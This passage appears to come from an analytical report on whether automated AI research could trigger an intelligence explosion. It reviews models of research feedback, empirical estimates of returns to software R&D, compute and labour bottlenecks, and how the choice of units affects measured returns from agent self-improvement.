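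A company that buys more chips or hires more staff raises v, which multiplies the whole right-hand side. This speeds up existing amplification but can't turn a shrinking effect into a growing one. If R is exactly one, m is zero whatever the value of v.

The delay also limits the benefit of faster progress. As v rises, m approaches (ln R)/τ, the rate at which the effect grows R-fold during each delay. Suppose R is 1.2 and the delay is six months. If progress makes difficulty rise at 20 percent a year, the effect of an extra improvement takes about 19 years to double. Making progress ten times as fast cuts this to 3.7 years, but no further speedup can bring it below 1.9 years without a shorter delay or a higher R.

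Burtsev simulates several strengths of feedback, all with a six-month delay and the same baseline research. Capability starts at 0, and the limit of the current research approach is 1. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of important tasks, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. The peak values of R in the table follow from his formula.

| Recursive gain, a | Peak R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
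| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Progress can be fast without amplification. With no feedback, tripling the baseline research would bring AGI in eight years, slightly sooner than in the scenario where R peaks at 2.1, but superintelligence would then take 32 years instead of 11. Amplification can also occur while progress is slow. In the scenario with a recursive gain of 3, R is above one only between about 11 and 30 percent of the way to the limit, long before AGI, and it exceeds one by so little that the change would be hard to notice at the time.

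The threshold also matters less for the dates than it might seem. In the second row, feedback that never amplifies still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. These figures are only illustrative, however. Burtsev based the 24-year baseline loosely on expert surveys and, because there are no direct measurements of feedback strength, chose values that would produce different kinds of growth.

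In every scenario where amplification begins, it eventually ends, because the realized recursive gain has a maximum while difficulty rises without bound as capability approaches its limit. Burtsev sets difficulty at σ = 2/(1 − x), where x is capability as a fraction of that limit, so σ is 2 at the start, 4 halfway to the limit and 20 at 90 percent. Even in the fastest scenario, R falls below one about 87 percent of the way to the limit.

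This result follows from assuming a limit. In Jones's equation, a 1% gain in technology raises the difficulty of further gains by a fixed percentage, whatever the level of technology, so the equation has no limit that would end amplification. Burtsev's assumption is reasonable for a single approach to AI, and he allows that a new architecture could move the limit and start another period of amplification. Ord lists several possible limits, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network and the information available in training data. An explosion could stop at any of these, well below the highest intelligence that physics allows.

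Burtsev also applies the reproduction number to groups of companies. Each company can have an R below one while the group has an R above one, if improvements at one company help the others enough. In his simulation, an open group of this kind takes 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, while companies that share little take 6.1 years, even though the leading one starts with an R of one by itself. This is close to Hanson's picture of shared innovation, except that growth can become self-amplifying.

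### Growth spurts

The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe face another kind of ceiling, set by the algorithms that AI does not improve. When a system needs two algorithms, their computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall efficiency, and AI improves only the second algorithm. Suppose that algorithm initially uses 90 of every 100 units of computing power. Doubling its efficiency cuts the total from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises by 82 percent. Further doublings add 69, 53, 36 and 22 percent. The gains eventually shrink by about half each time, so the logarithms of the growth factors have a finite sum. Overall efficiency can never rise more than tenfold, because the first algorithm still uses 10 units. Shorter cycles would only make efficiency approach that limit sooner.

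Progress can still accelerate on the way there. Suppose that a one percent gain in the second algorithm speeds up further work on it by 0.2 percent directly, as in Jones's equation with β at 0.8. Suppose also that a one percent gain in overall efficiency makes AI enough better at research to speed up that work by 1.5 percent. If s is the second algorithm's share of computing costs, overall growth accelerates as long as

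0.2 + 1.5s − (1 − s) > 1

As the share falls, an improvement to the second algorithm does less to make AI better at research, which reduces the middle term. It also adds less to overall efficiency, which the subtracted term accounts for. At a share of 90 percent, the left-hand side is 1.45 and growth accelerates. The left-hand side falls to one when the share reaches 72 percent, by which time the system is 2.8 times as efficient as at the start, and growth slows from then on. A company that measured its feedback early on would correctly find that progress was accelerating, but would be wrong to expect the acceleration to continue.

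The slowdown might not happen if AI also begins to improve the first algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when engineers make a trained model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. Progress could therefore come in several spurts, each beginning when AI becomes useful for another part of the work.

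## Estimates from the history of software research

AI has never done all of its own research, so the existing estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all of it. An estimate needs a record of how efficient the software was over time, a record of how much research went into improving it, and an equation, usually Jones's, that links the two.

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the average growth rate of efficiency by the average growth rate of research effort. This works because, under Jones's equation, efficiency grows r times as fast as research effort in the long run.

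### The rest of the economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, is the usual reference point. It compares research effort with results in several industries and in the American economy as a whole. For the whole economy, it measures results by total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and equipment. Productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 percent, a ratio of about 0.27. The paper's own estimate, from a slightly different method, was 0.32. At that value, doubling research effort eventually makes the economy only about 25 percent more productive. If AI software behaved the same way, progress would slow after full automation.

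Erdil and colleagues fitted a fuller statistical model to the same data and got about 0.25. They also ran a statistical test and could not rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. Bloom and colleagues had calculated effort by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men, and the resulting series rises almost in step with productivity, so the 66 years of data contain about as much information on the separate values of λ and β as three years of unrelated data would.

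So anyone who trusts the figure of 0.32 needs another reason to think this measure of effort drives productivity. There may well be one, but the figure is a weak basis for predicting that returns in software will also be low.

### Chess programs

The best data on software come from the chess program Stockfish. Its developers publish the Elo rating gain from each update, along with a rule for how many Elo points extra computing power adds. Erdil and colleagues used this rule to convert rating gains into efficiency gains, counting about 100 Elo points as one doubling of efficiency. This gave them 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes.

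Their best estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.53 to 1.12. Research effort had a statistically significant effect this time, but including it in the model only slightly improved predictions of the last fifth of the data. Developers may also run more tests when they expect easy gains, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

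Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort gives a much higher r. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent, which puts r at 2.4, nearly three times the fuller estimate. This shortcut is inaccurate here because it attributes all progress to growth in effort. Stockfish would still have improved if the number of daily tests had stayed constant, but calculating r would then have meant dividing by zero. The shortcut works better when both series have been growing exponentially for a long time.

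### Four fields with one growth rate each

For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of efficiency gains over several years. They started with a wide distribution of possible values for r, with a median of 1 and a 90 percent interval from 0.03 to 37, and updated it using that single rate. They measured effort by the number of different authors publishing on the subject in OpenAlex, a database of academic papers.

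| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90 percent interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. Efficiency here means needing fewer trials, not necessarily less computing power. Logic solvers check whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once. Linear programming finds the best plan under certain kinds of constraint, such as the cheapest delivery schedule.

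All four medians are above one, but only the interval for logic solvers lies entirely above it. That result depends on a rough inference. A survey of these solvers had concluded that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware, so Erdil and colleagues assumed that the algorithms had the two-year doubling time of Moore's law.

The fits also produced some implausible values for λ. The median for computer vision is 1.41, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.7 times as fast, with no slowdown from researchers getting in one another's way. A single growth rate can narrow down the ratio λ/β while leaving both exponents uncertain. That uncertainty affects forecasts because the pace of acceleration depends on the difference between the exponents.

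*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI's summary of its own research, puts the most weight on chess. It concludes that returns above one are very plausible, but the data are not strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone. Hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware let researchers find better algorithms.

### Adjusting the estimate for modern AI

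Eth and Davidson considered computer vision the most relevant of these fields, because it relies on the same kind of neural networks as today's leading systems. They also made a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The median algorithm in a broad survey became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, though they warn against relying on this estimate.

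Eth and Davidson then argued that all these figures leave out two sources of progress. Developers improve models after the main training run by fine-tuning them and giving them better tools, and newer models can do things that older ones could not do at all. They thought that each of these might double r. Doubling the computer vision estimate twice would give 5.6, but their best guess was a range of about 1 to 4.

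Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) went through the adjustments one at a time, including several that reduce r.

| Step | Reason | r after this step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Smarter models | Doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings in the number of AI researchers | 2.8 |
| Post-training gains | Fine-tuning, tools and prompting add to better training | 4 |
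| Fewer extra experiments | Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Fixed hardware scale | Researchers can no longer look for easy gains at each new scale | 1.7 |
| Approaching limits | Returns get worse as software nears its best possible efficiency | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the starting point only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel out. The first increase, which accounts for smarter models, draws on experiments with small models, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Forethought chose 2. If the rest of the calculation stays the same, a factor of 1.7 gives a final r of about 1.0, and 2.5 gives 1.5. Without this adjustment, r would be 0.6.

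Forethought based its reduction for fixed hardware scale on two measurements of training efficiency in image recognition. Epoch found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, whereas OpenAI, which held performance at a fixed level, found that it doubled every 16 months. Forethought therefore multiplied r by 9/16. But OpenAI's data end in 2019 and Epoch's in 2022, so the difference may have other causes too.

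Forethought treats r as equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 3.6 on a logarithmic scale. About 58 percent of that range is above one, which is why it estimates a roughly 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. The probability therefore depends on Forethought's judgement about the median and width of the range.

### What the estimates imply for speed

Forethought also forecast how much progress an explosion would produce. It estimated a probability of about 60 percent that at least three years of AI progress would occur within one year, and about 20 percent that at least ten years would. For the same amounts of progress within four months, the probabilities were about 40 and 10 percent. For scale, GPT-2 and ChatGPT were released three years apart.

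A year of progress here means the combined effect of a year of software improvements and growth in computing power at recent rates. Forethought assumed that software contributed half, so three years of progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software improvements. The forecast is conservative in holding computing power fixed.

The forecasts depend on much more than r. In Forethought's scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Forethought expects this to speed up software progress immediately by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. If the pace stayed at eight times the old one, a year would bring eight years of software progress, equivalent to four years of overall progress. So the forecast of three years of overall progress in one year requires no acceleration after the first jump. But ten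 years of progress in one year would require a pace averaging 20 times the old one, and software that can improve by many orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) makes a more dramatic forecast, using estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill had published the year before. Ho and Whitfill applied the method of Erdil and colleagues to three areas of AI. Their central estimates of r were 1.26 for computer vision (90 percent interval 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21). For reinforcement learning, the interval was 0.38 to 2.71. Chan and colleagues calculated that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way,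 progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

Their calculation uses the average fitted exponents, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The first software doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. The implausibly high values of λ shorten the timeline. With the same r, a tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1, and about three years if λ is 0.6, the value Forethought uses. The threshold is the same in all three cases, but the time available to respond doubles.

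### Newer estimates from AI companies

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort in language models by counting papers, and also by combining staff and computing power at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold, and training efficiency roughly tripled. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight because it accounted for about two-thirds of research costs. These figures imply an r of about 0.96, which is below the threshold and half their above-threshold estimate from paper counts.

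Tadepalli made a newer estimate in October 2026, based mainly on the efficiency of running AI systems. The main source tracks the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Better algorithms reduced that requirement about 3.2-fold a year. Because this figure comes from a few openly available models, Tadepalli averaged it with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowered the rate to about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year.

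Dividing these growth rates, measured on a logarithmic scale, gives a return of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Using the GPQA figure alone would have given about 1.36. This shortcut overestimated r in chess but came much closer to the fuller estimates in computer vision and reinforcement learning. The data also cover different periods, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and the GPQA data run only from April 2024 to November 2025.

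A second condition in Tadepalli's model is that AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. To estimate this, Tadepalli used measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures how long people take to do the tasks that a model fails half the time. That length has recently doubled about every four months. Tadepalli attributed 46 percent of the growth to software and estimated that each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that previously only people could do. The resulting return was 3.45, well above the threshold of one, but the interval was 0.60 to 8.22.

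Both conditions held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent.

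### Which way the errors push

The most serious problem is that computing power grew throughout the periods these estimates cover, while the threshold of one applies to a loop with fixed computing power. If researchers found better algorithms partly because they had more computing power each year, the estimates overstate the contribution of their labour, and r would be lower once computing power stopped growing.

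Some evidence directly supports this. Chan and colleagues point out that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. Research described by Josephson in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly indicates that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most computing power to find and test. In one simple model, Ho and Whitfill found that holding computing power fixed would cut all their estimates by about two-thirds, to below one. Forethought makes a comparable adjustment of only a quarter, from 4 to 3. The difference depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments.

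Poor measures of research effort can bias estimates of r in either direction. Counts of language-model papers leave out useful work in neighbouring fields. For example, language models link their layers with residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision research. Company headcounts leave out universities. If software efficiency and company staff both double every year, r appears to be 1. But if all relevant research, including university work, doubles only every 18 months, the true value is 1.5. Ho and Whitfill think university research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, which would make estimates based on company data too low. However, ideas from universities may often fail at the scale of the largest models, and company data would then be the better measure.

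Measuring research effort by headcount also assumes that all researchers are equally productive. If companies that double their staff each year have to hire less experienced people, useful effort grows more slowly than headcount, and the true r is higher than estimated. The true r is lower if new recruits are better than existing staff.

Leaving out post-training gains makes estimates of r too low. Company headcounts include people who work on fine-tuning and tools, so an estimate that measures only training efficiency counts their effort but leaves out much of what they achieve. Chan and colleagues add that treating smarter models as simply a larger number of models, which Tadepalli also questions, could have the same effect.

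According to Chan and colleagues, nobody knows whether research yields similar returns on training efficiency and running efficiency, so using the first in place of the second could make estimates too high or too low. Running costs are also hard to summarise in one number. Chan and colleagues cite data in which the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Some of that fall came from cheaper hardware, but the range is still far wider than the gap between r values of 0.8 and 1.5.

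Many estimates also assume that software improved at a constant rate. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for this weak, and note that the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress. If so, a single average could understate recent progress, but r would be higher only if research effort had not also sped up.

Averaging over several fields does not correct for growing computing power, because it grew in all of them. Researchers can reduce the errors that make r too low by collecting better data on the same history, but no amount of data from a period when computing power grew rapidly can directly show what happens when it stops growing.

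### Experiments instead of history

For this reason, Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would now be more useful than further analysis of past trends. One experiment they propose would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how many improvements they find. Randomizing the budgets would help separate the effect of computing power from that of researchers' skill. If teams with small budgets did nearly as well as teams with large ones, the estimates from past data would need only a small reduction.

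A related experiment would take algorithms that work well in small training runs and test them in progressively larger ones. If most of the gains persisted, automated researchers could do much of their work with small experiments. Otherwise, each important idea would need to be tested in a large training run, and adding researchers would help much less.

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better training data. Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, and measure how much each change contributes. Ho and Whitfill would consider a software explosion less likely if most of the improvement came from data. An explosion would still be possible, since AI systems can filter data and write new training problems.

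Cost is the main obstacle. Testing whether an idea works at the scale of the largest models requires enough computing power to train one, which few organisations have. A short experiment also can't fully measure r. Randomly assigned budgets can show how much an extra computer or researcher adds today, but r also depends on how much harder research becomes after each doubling of efficiency. Measuring that requires following the same line of research through several doublings.

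AI companies are in the best position to make these estimates, because they can track their algorithms, staff and computing power over time. Cunningham and colleagues say that two of the biggest unknowns companies could help resolve are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside them and how they split research spending between people and computing. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report such figures.

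## Compute, human work and money as limits on the loop

The historical estimates of r come from years in which AI companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time. With automated research, better software could multiply the number of researchers within months while the chips available for their experiments stayed the same. Whether the loop keeps accelerating then depends on how well extra researchers can substitute for extra experiments.

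### When one input stands still

Suppose that research effort combines labour, L, with computing power for experiments, K:

effort = K^γ · L^(1−γ)

If γ, the weight on computing power, is 0.5, doubling both inputs doubles the effort, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 41 percent. An r of 1.25 measured while both inputs grew falls to 0.625 when computing power stops growing, because each extra percent of labour then adds only half a percent of effort. Acceleration would require the original r to exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 2 here. If γ were two-thirds, the share Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI, the original r would have to exceed 3.

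This formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ (a different quantity from Burtsev's σ), is exactly one. The elasticity measures how easily one input replaces the other. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to computing power, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ percent more computing power per researcher. When σ is zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

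Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for explosive growth in each case, assuming that AI can do all the labour and that computing power is fixed. In the notation of Jones's equation, the conditions are:

- λ > β if σ is above one, which is the usual threshold for r
- (1−γ)λ > β if σ equals one
- β < 0 if σ is below one

If σ is below one, adding AI researchers can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. Once effort is near that ceiling, growth can speed up only if ideas get easier to find as technology improves (a negative β). Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible because it would let a fixed team of human researchers produce an explosion without AI.

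These conditions describe the very long run, and a σ slightly below one can allow a large speed-up before then. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows but computing power stays fixed, if the two inputs start out equally important.

| Growth in labour | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10-fold | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100-fold | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
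| 100,000-fold | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | Unlimited |

Acceleration ends well before effort reaches its ceiling. With a σ of 0.83 and an r of 3, for example, progress speeds up only until the supply of AI labour has grown 32-fold, at which point effort is about 4.2 times its starting level. Effort keeps rising after that, but too slowly to keep up with the growing difficulty of research.

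### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They compared computing power per employee with the ratio of wages to computing prices. If companies minimise their costs, the slope of that relationship on logarithmic scales equals σ.

The estimate of σ using raw computing power is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As computing became much cheaper relative to staff, companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, which is what happens when two inputs are substitutes.

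Their other version counts near-frontier experiments, because researchers may need to test ideas at close to the size of the largest models, which have grown enormously. Whitfill and Wu divided each company's research computing by the computing power of its training runs to get the number of these experiments it could run. This gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

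The results conflict because computing power got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing. That growing share suggests that computing replaces labour easily if the price of computing is falling, but that labour is a poor replacement for computing if the price is rising.

Both estimates are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for 2024, with about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. An error in the ratio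 wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but the published data can't show whether it did.

The higher estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing. One alternative method lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but their own condition for an explosion is far stricter when the estimate is below one. They also point out that if the version with raw computing power were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

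### Borrowing an estimate from manufacturing

Researchers at Epoch AI have looked to other industries for a plausible elasticity of substitution. One study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity between labour and capital at about 0.7. The same value in AI research would cap progress at roughly six times its present pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research.

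In economic studies, the ratio of labour to capital often changes by only about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. These studies also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. In a survey of eight human AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee.

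Substitution also tends to be easier in the long run, perhaps because industries redesign their methods around whatever is plentiful. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might complete such a redesign in days or weeks. They could choose better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or work on improvements that need little computing power, such as a better harness. Only one of these routes has to work, so Forethought finds it implausible that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress by less than a factor of ten.

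These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they do not provide a measured replacement. Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. It argues that differences within this range matter little until the supply of labour has grown about 100,000-fold. By the table's figures they matter sooner, since a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if σ is 1. Overall, Forethought tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

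Forethought also challenges the assumption that the number of experiments is fixed. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level. This doesn't help if the experiments have to be near the frontier, because the same algorithms also make the company's largest models more advanced. Forethought replies that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments has shrunk over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, but algorithmic progress did not slow.

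### Algorithms that pay off at scale

That reply is much weaker if the steady improvement came partly from using known algorithms in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that it did in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain by removing improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more computing power it then needed to predict text equally well.

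Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together they made the small transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network that many language models used before transformers. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some improvements must partly duplicate others.

The gains were much larger for larger models. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the required accuracy increased. Extrapolating to 2023 computing budgets gives a 352-fold gain from switching to an early form of transformer. A better rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more training text multiplies that gain by 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88 percent of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

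The transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with scale, so measured efficiency can rise without new discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if companies kept enlarging the same kind of transformer at the usual rate, this advantage would grow by about 63 percent a year. The same models would have a constant twofold advantage over a slightly simpler transformer, so measured against that baseline, their efficiency would not rise.

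The same researchers making the same discoveries can therefore have a different r depending on the scale at which efficiency is measured. Suppose research effort had doubled every year. The 3,360-fold gain at growing budgets is about 2.1-fold a year, which gives an r of roughly 1.07. At one small, fixed budget, Gundlach and colleagues put the gain over about a decade at perhaps 20-fold, for an r of roughly 0.4.

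A company that stopped buying chips today would probably be somewhere in between. Its training runs are already large, so it would benefit fully from any new algorithm that works well at that size. But its existing algorithms would no longer gain from larger runs, and it could not test whether a disappointing idea would work at a still larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* therefore treats scale-dependent algorithms as part of a plausible argument either for or against a software explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

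The large numbers are extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable values inside a network. They depend heavily on how well LSTMs would have scaled. Tadepalli quotes a total of 6,930-fold from the same study, about twice the figure in its current version. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most software progress.

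### Tasks that only people can do

Research can also run short of people. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do a share a of all research tasks and people must do the rest. Even with unlimited computing power to run AI researchers, total research output can't exceed the output of the human staff alone multiplied by

(1 − a)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, output can reach at most about 6 times the human level when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90 percent. If no task can substitute for another, the limits fall to 2 and 10 times.

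Tadepalli rewrites the model's two conditions for acceleration as returns that must both exceed one, so the smaller return determines whether progress accelerates in the long run. The efficiency return is the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles, and its central estimate is 1.07. The capability return is the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles, and its central estimate is 3.45. At these estimates, each doubling of cumulative research raises the supply of AI labour about 2.1-fold and the limit set by human-only tasks about 11-fold.

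Looking at either return by itself overstates the chance of an explosion in the model. The efficiency return was above one in 56 percent of Tadepalli's simulations and the capability return in 85 percent, but both were above one in only 49 percent. The smaller of the two returns in each simulation had a median of 0.99, though each return had a median above one.

The model also implies that policies to prevent an explosion should focus on efficiency. Starting from the central estimates, lowering the efficiency return by about 6 percent would be enough to prevent one, no matter how fast AI learned new tasks. The capability return could fall by more than two-thirds before it became smaller than the efficiency return.

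That 6 percent margin is far narrower than the uncertainty in the data. One of the four figures behind Tadepalli's efficiency estimate is the scale-independent part of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found, about 2.6-fold over eleven years. Using that figure alone would lower the efficiency return to roughly 0.1. This is probably too pessimistic, because it excludes the gains from discoveries such as the transformer, but it shows how much the answer depends on which gains would continue with fixed hardware.

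Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments, so a shortage of experiments could slow progress even when both returns are above one. But the model also assumes that people always do some of the tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research and may understate how fast progress could be.

### Buying the missing inputs

If better AI earns its developer more money, the developer can buy more chips, and computing power becomes part of the loop rather than an outside input. When labour and experiments are complements, steady exponential growth in computing power raises the ceiling on research at a steady rate. This can support exponential progress, but lasting acceleration requires the growth rate of computing power to rise.

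Cunningham and colleagues take the general condition for combined loops from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues and apply it to AI. Progress accelerates if

cs/β + yt + cye/β > 1

Each letter other than β is the percentage effect of a one percent change:

- c is the gain in AI capability from better algorithms.
- s is the increase in the pace of research from better capability.
- y is the increase in economic output, or in a company's revenue, from better capability.
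- t is the gain in capability from more training compute and data.
- e is the increase in the pace of research from more computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers.

The term cs/β represents the software loop, in which better AI finds better algorithms. The term yt represents better AI earning money that pays for larger training runs and more data. The term cye/β represents that money paying for computing power, which helps researchers find better algorithms.

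Suppose β is 0.8, c is 1 and s is 0.56. The software loop then contributes 0.7, so progress would slow down if hardware were fixed. If y is 0.2, t is 1 and e is 0.6, larger training runs contribute another 0.2 and computing power for research another 0.15. The total is 1.05, so progress accelerates, although none of the loops could sustain acceleration alone. The training loop needs no new algorithms, so in principle it could produce acceleration by itself if y and t were large enough.

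The condition assumes that chips and data accumulate in proportion to output. That may be reasonable for a single company, whose orders have little effect on the price of chips. If every AI company expands at once, prices are likely to rise until manufacturers build more factories. Cunningham and colleagues leave the larger economic loops out of their main calculation, partly because they expect these loops to be slower than the software loop.

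The loop through the wider economy looks weak so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of only 1.4 percent over the next three.

The loop through AI companies' own revenue may be stronger, since that revenue has been growing about threefold a year. But investors still provide most of the money these companies spend. Money invested in a data centre is part of the feedback only if the investor paid because the latest model was better, and is otherwise an outside input. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want estimates of how the companies' financing costs change when their models improve.

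## Choosing units for gains and for effort

Whitfill and Wu analyzed the same four companies in two ways, counting raw computing power in one and near-frontier experiments in the other, and reached opposite conclusions. Units matter just as much when an AI agent improves itself over several cycles, because returns from the same run can appear to rise, hold steady or fall depending on how its developers measure gains and effort.

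### One run, three measures of gain

Suppose an agent solves 50 percent of a set of test tasks. It rewrites its own harness three times, and its score rises to 75, 87.5 and then 93.75 percent. In percentage points, each gain is half the size of the one before. But the agent's failure rate halves with each rewrite, from 50 percent to 25, 12.5 and then 6.25 percent, so the proportional reduction in failures is constant.

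Log-odds give a result in between. The odds of success, meaning successes per failure, rise from 1 to 3, 7 and 15, so their natural logarithms rise by 1.10, 0.85 and 0.76. If the agent kept halving its errors, these gains would level off at about 0.69, the logarithm of 2. Elo ratings are log-odds on a different scale, so if the scores were a chess program's results against one opponent, the gains would be 191, 147 and 132 Elo points.

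Now suppose the agent's tokens, the pieces of text a language model reads and writes, cost $1,000 in the first cycle, $1,500 in the second and $2,250 in the third.

| Gain | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage points | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Halvings of the error rate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-odds | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Percentage points per $1,000 | 25 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| Halvings per $1,000 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
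| Log-odds per $1,000 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

Returns per dollar fall on every measure, but by very different amounts. In the third cycle, a dollar buys 11 percent as many percentage points of improvement as in the first, but 44 percent as many halvings of the error rate.

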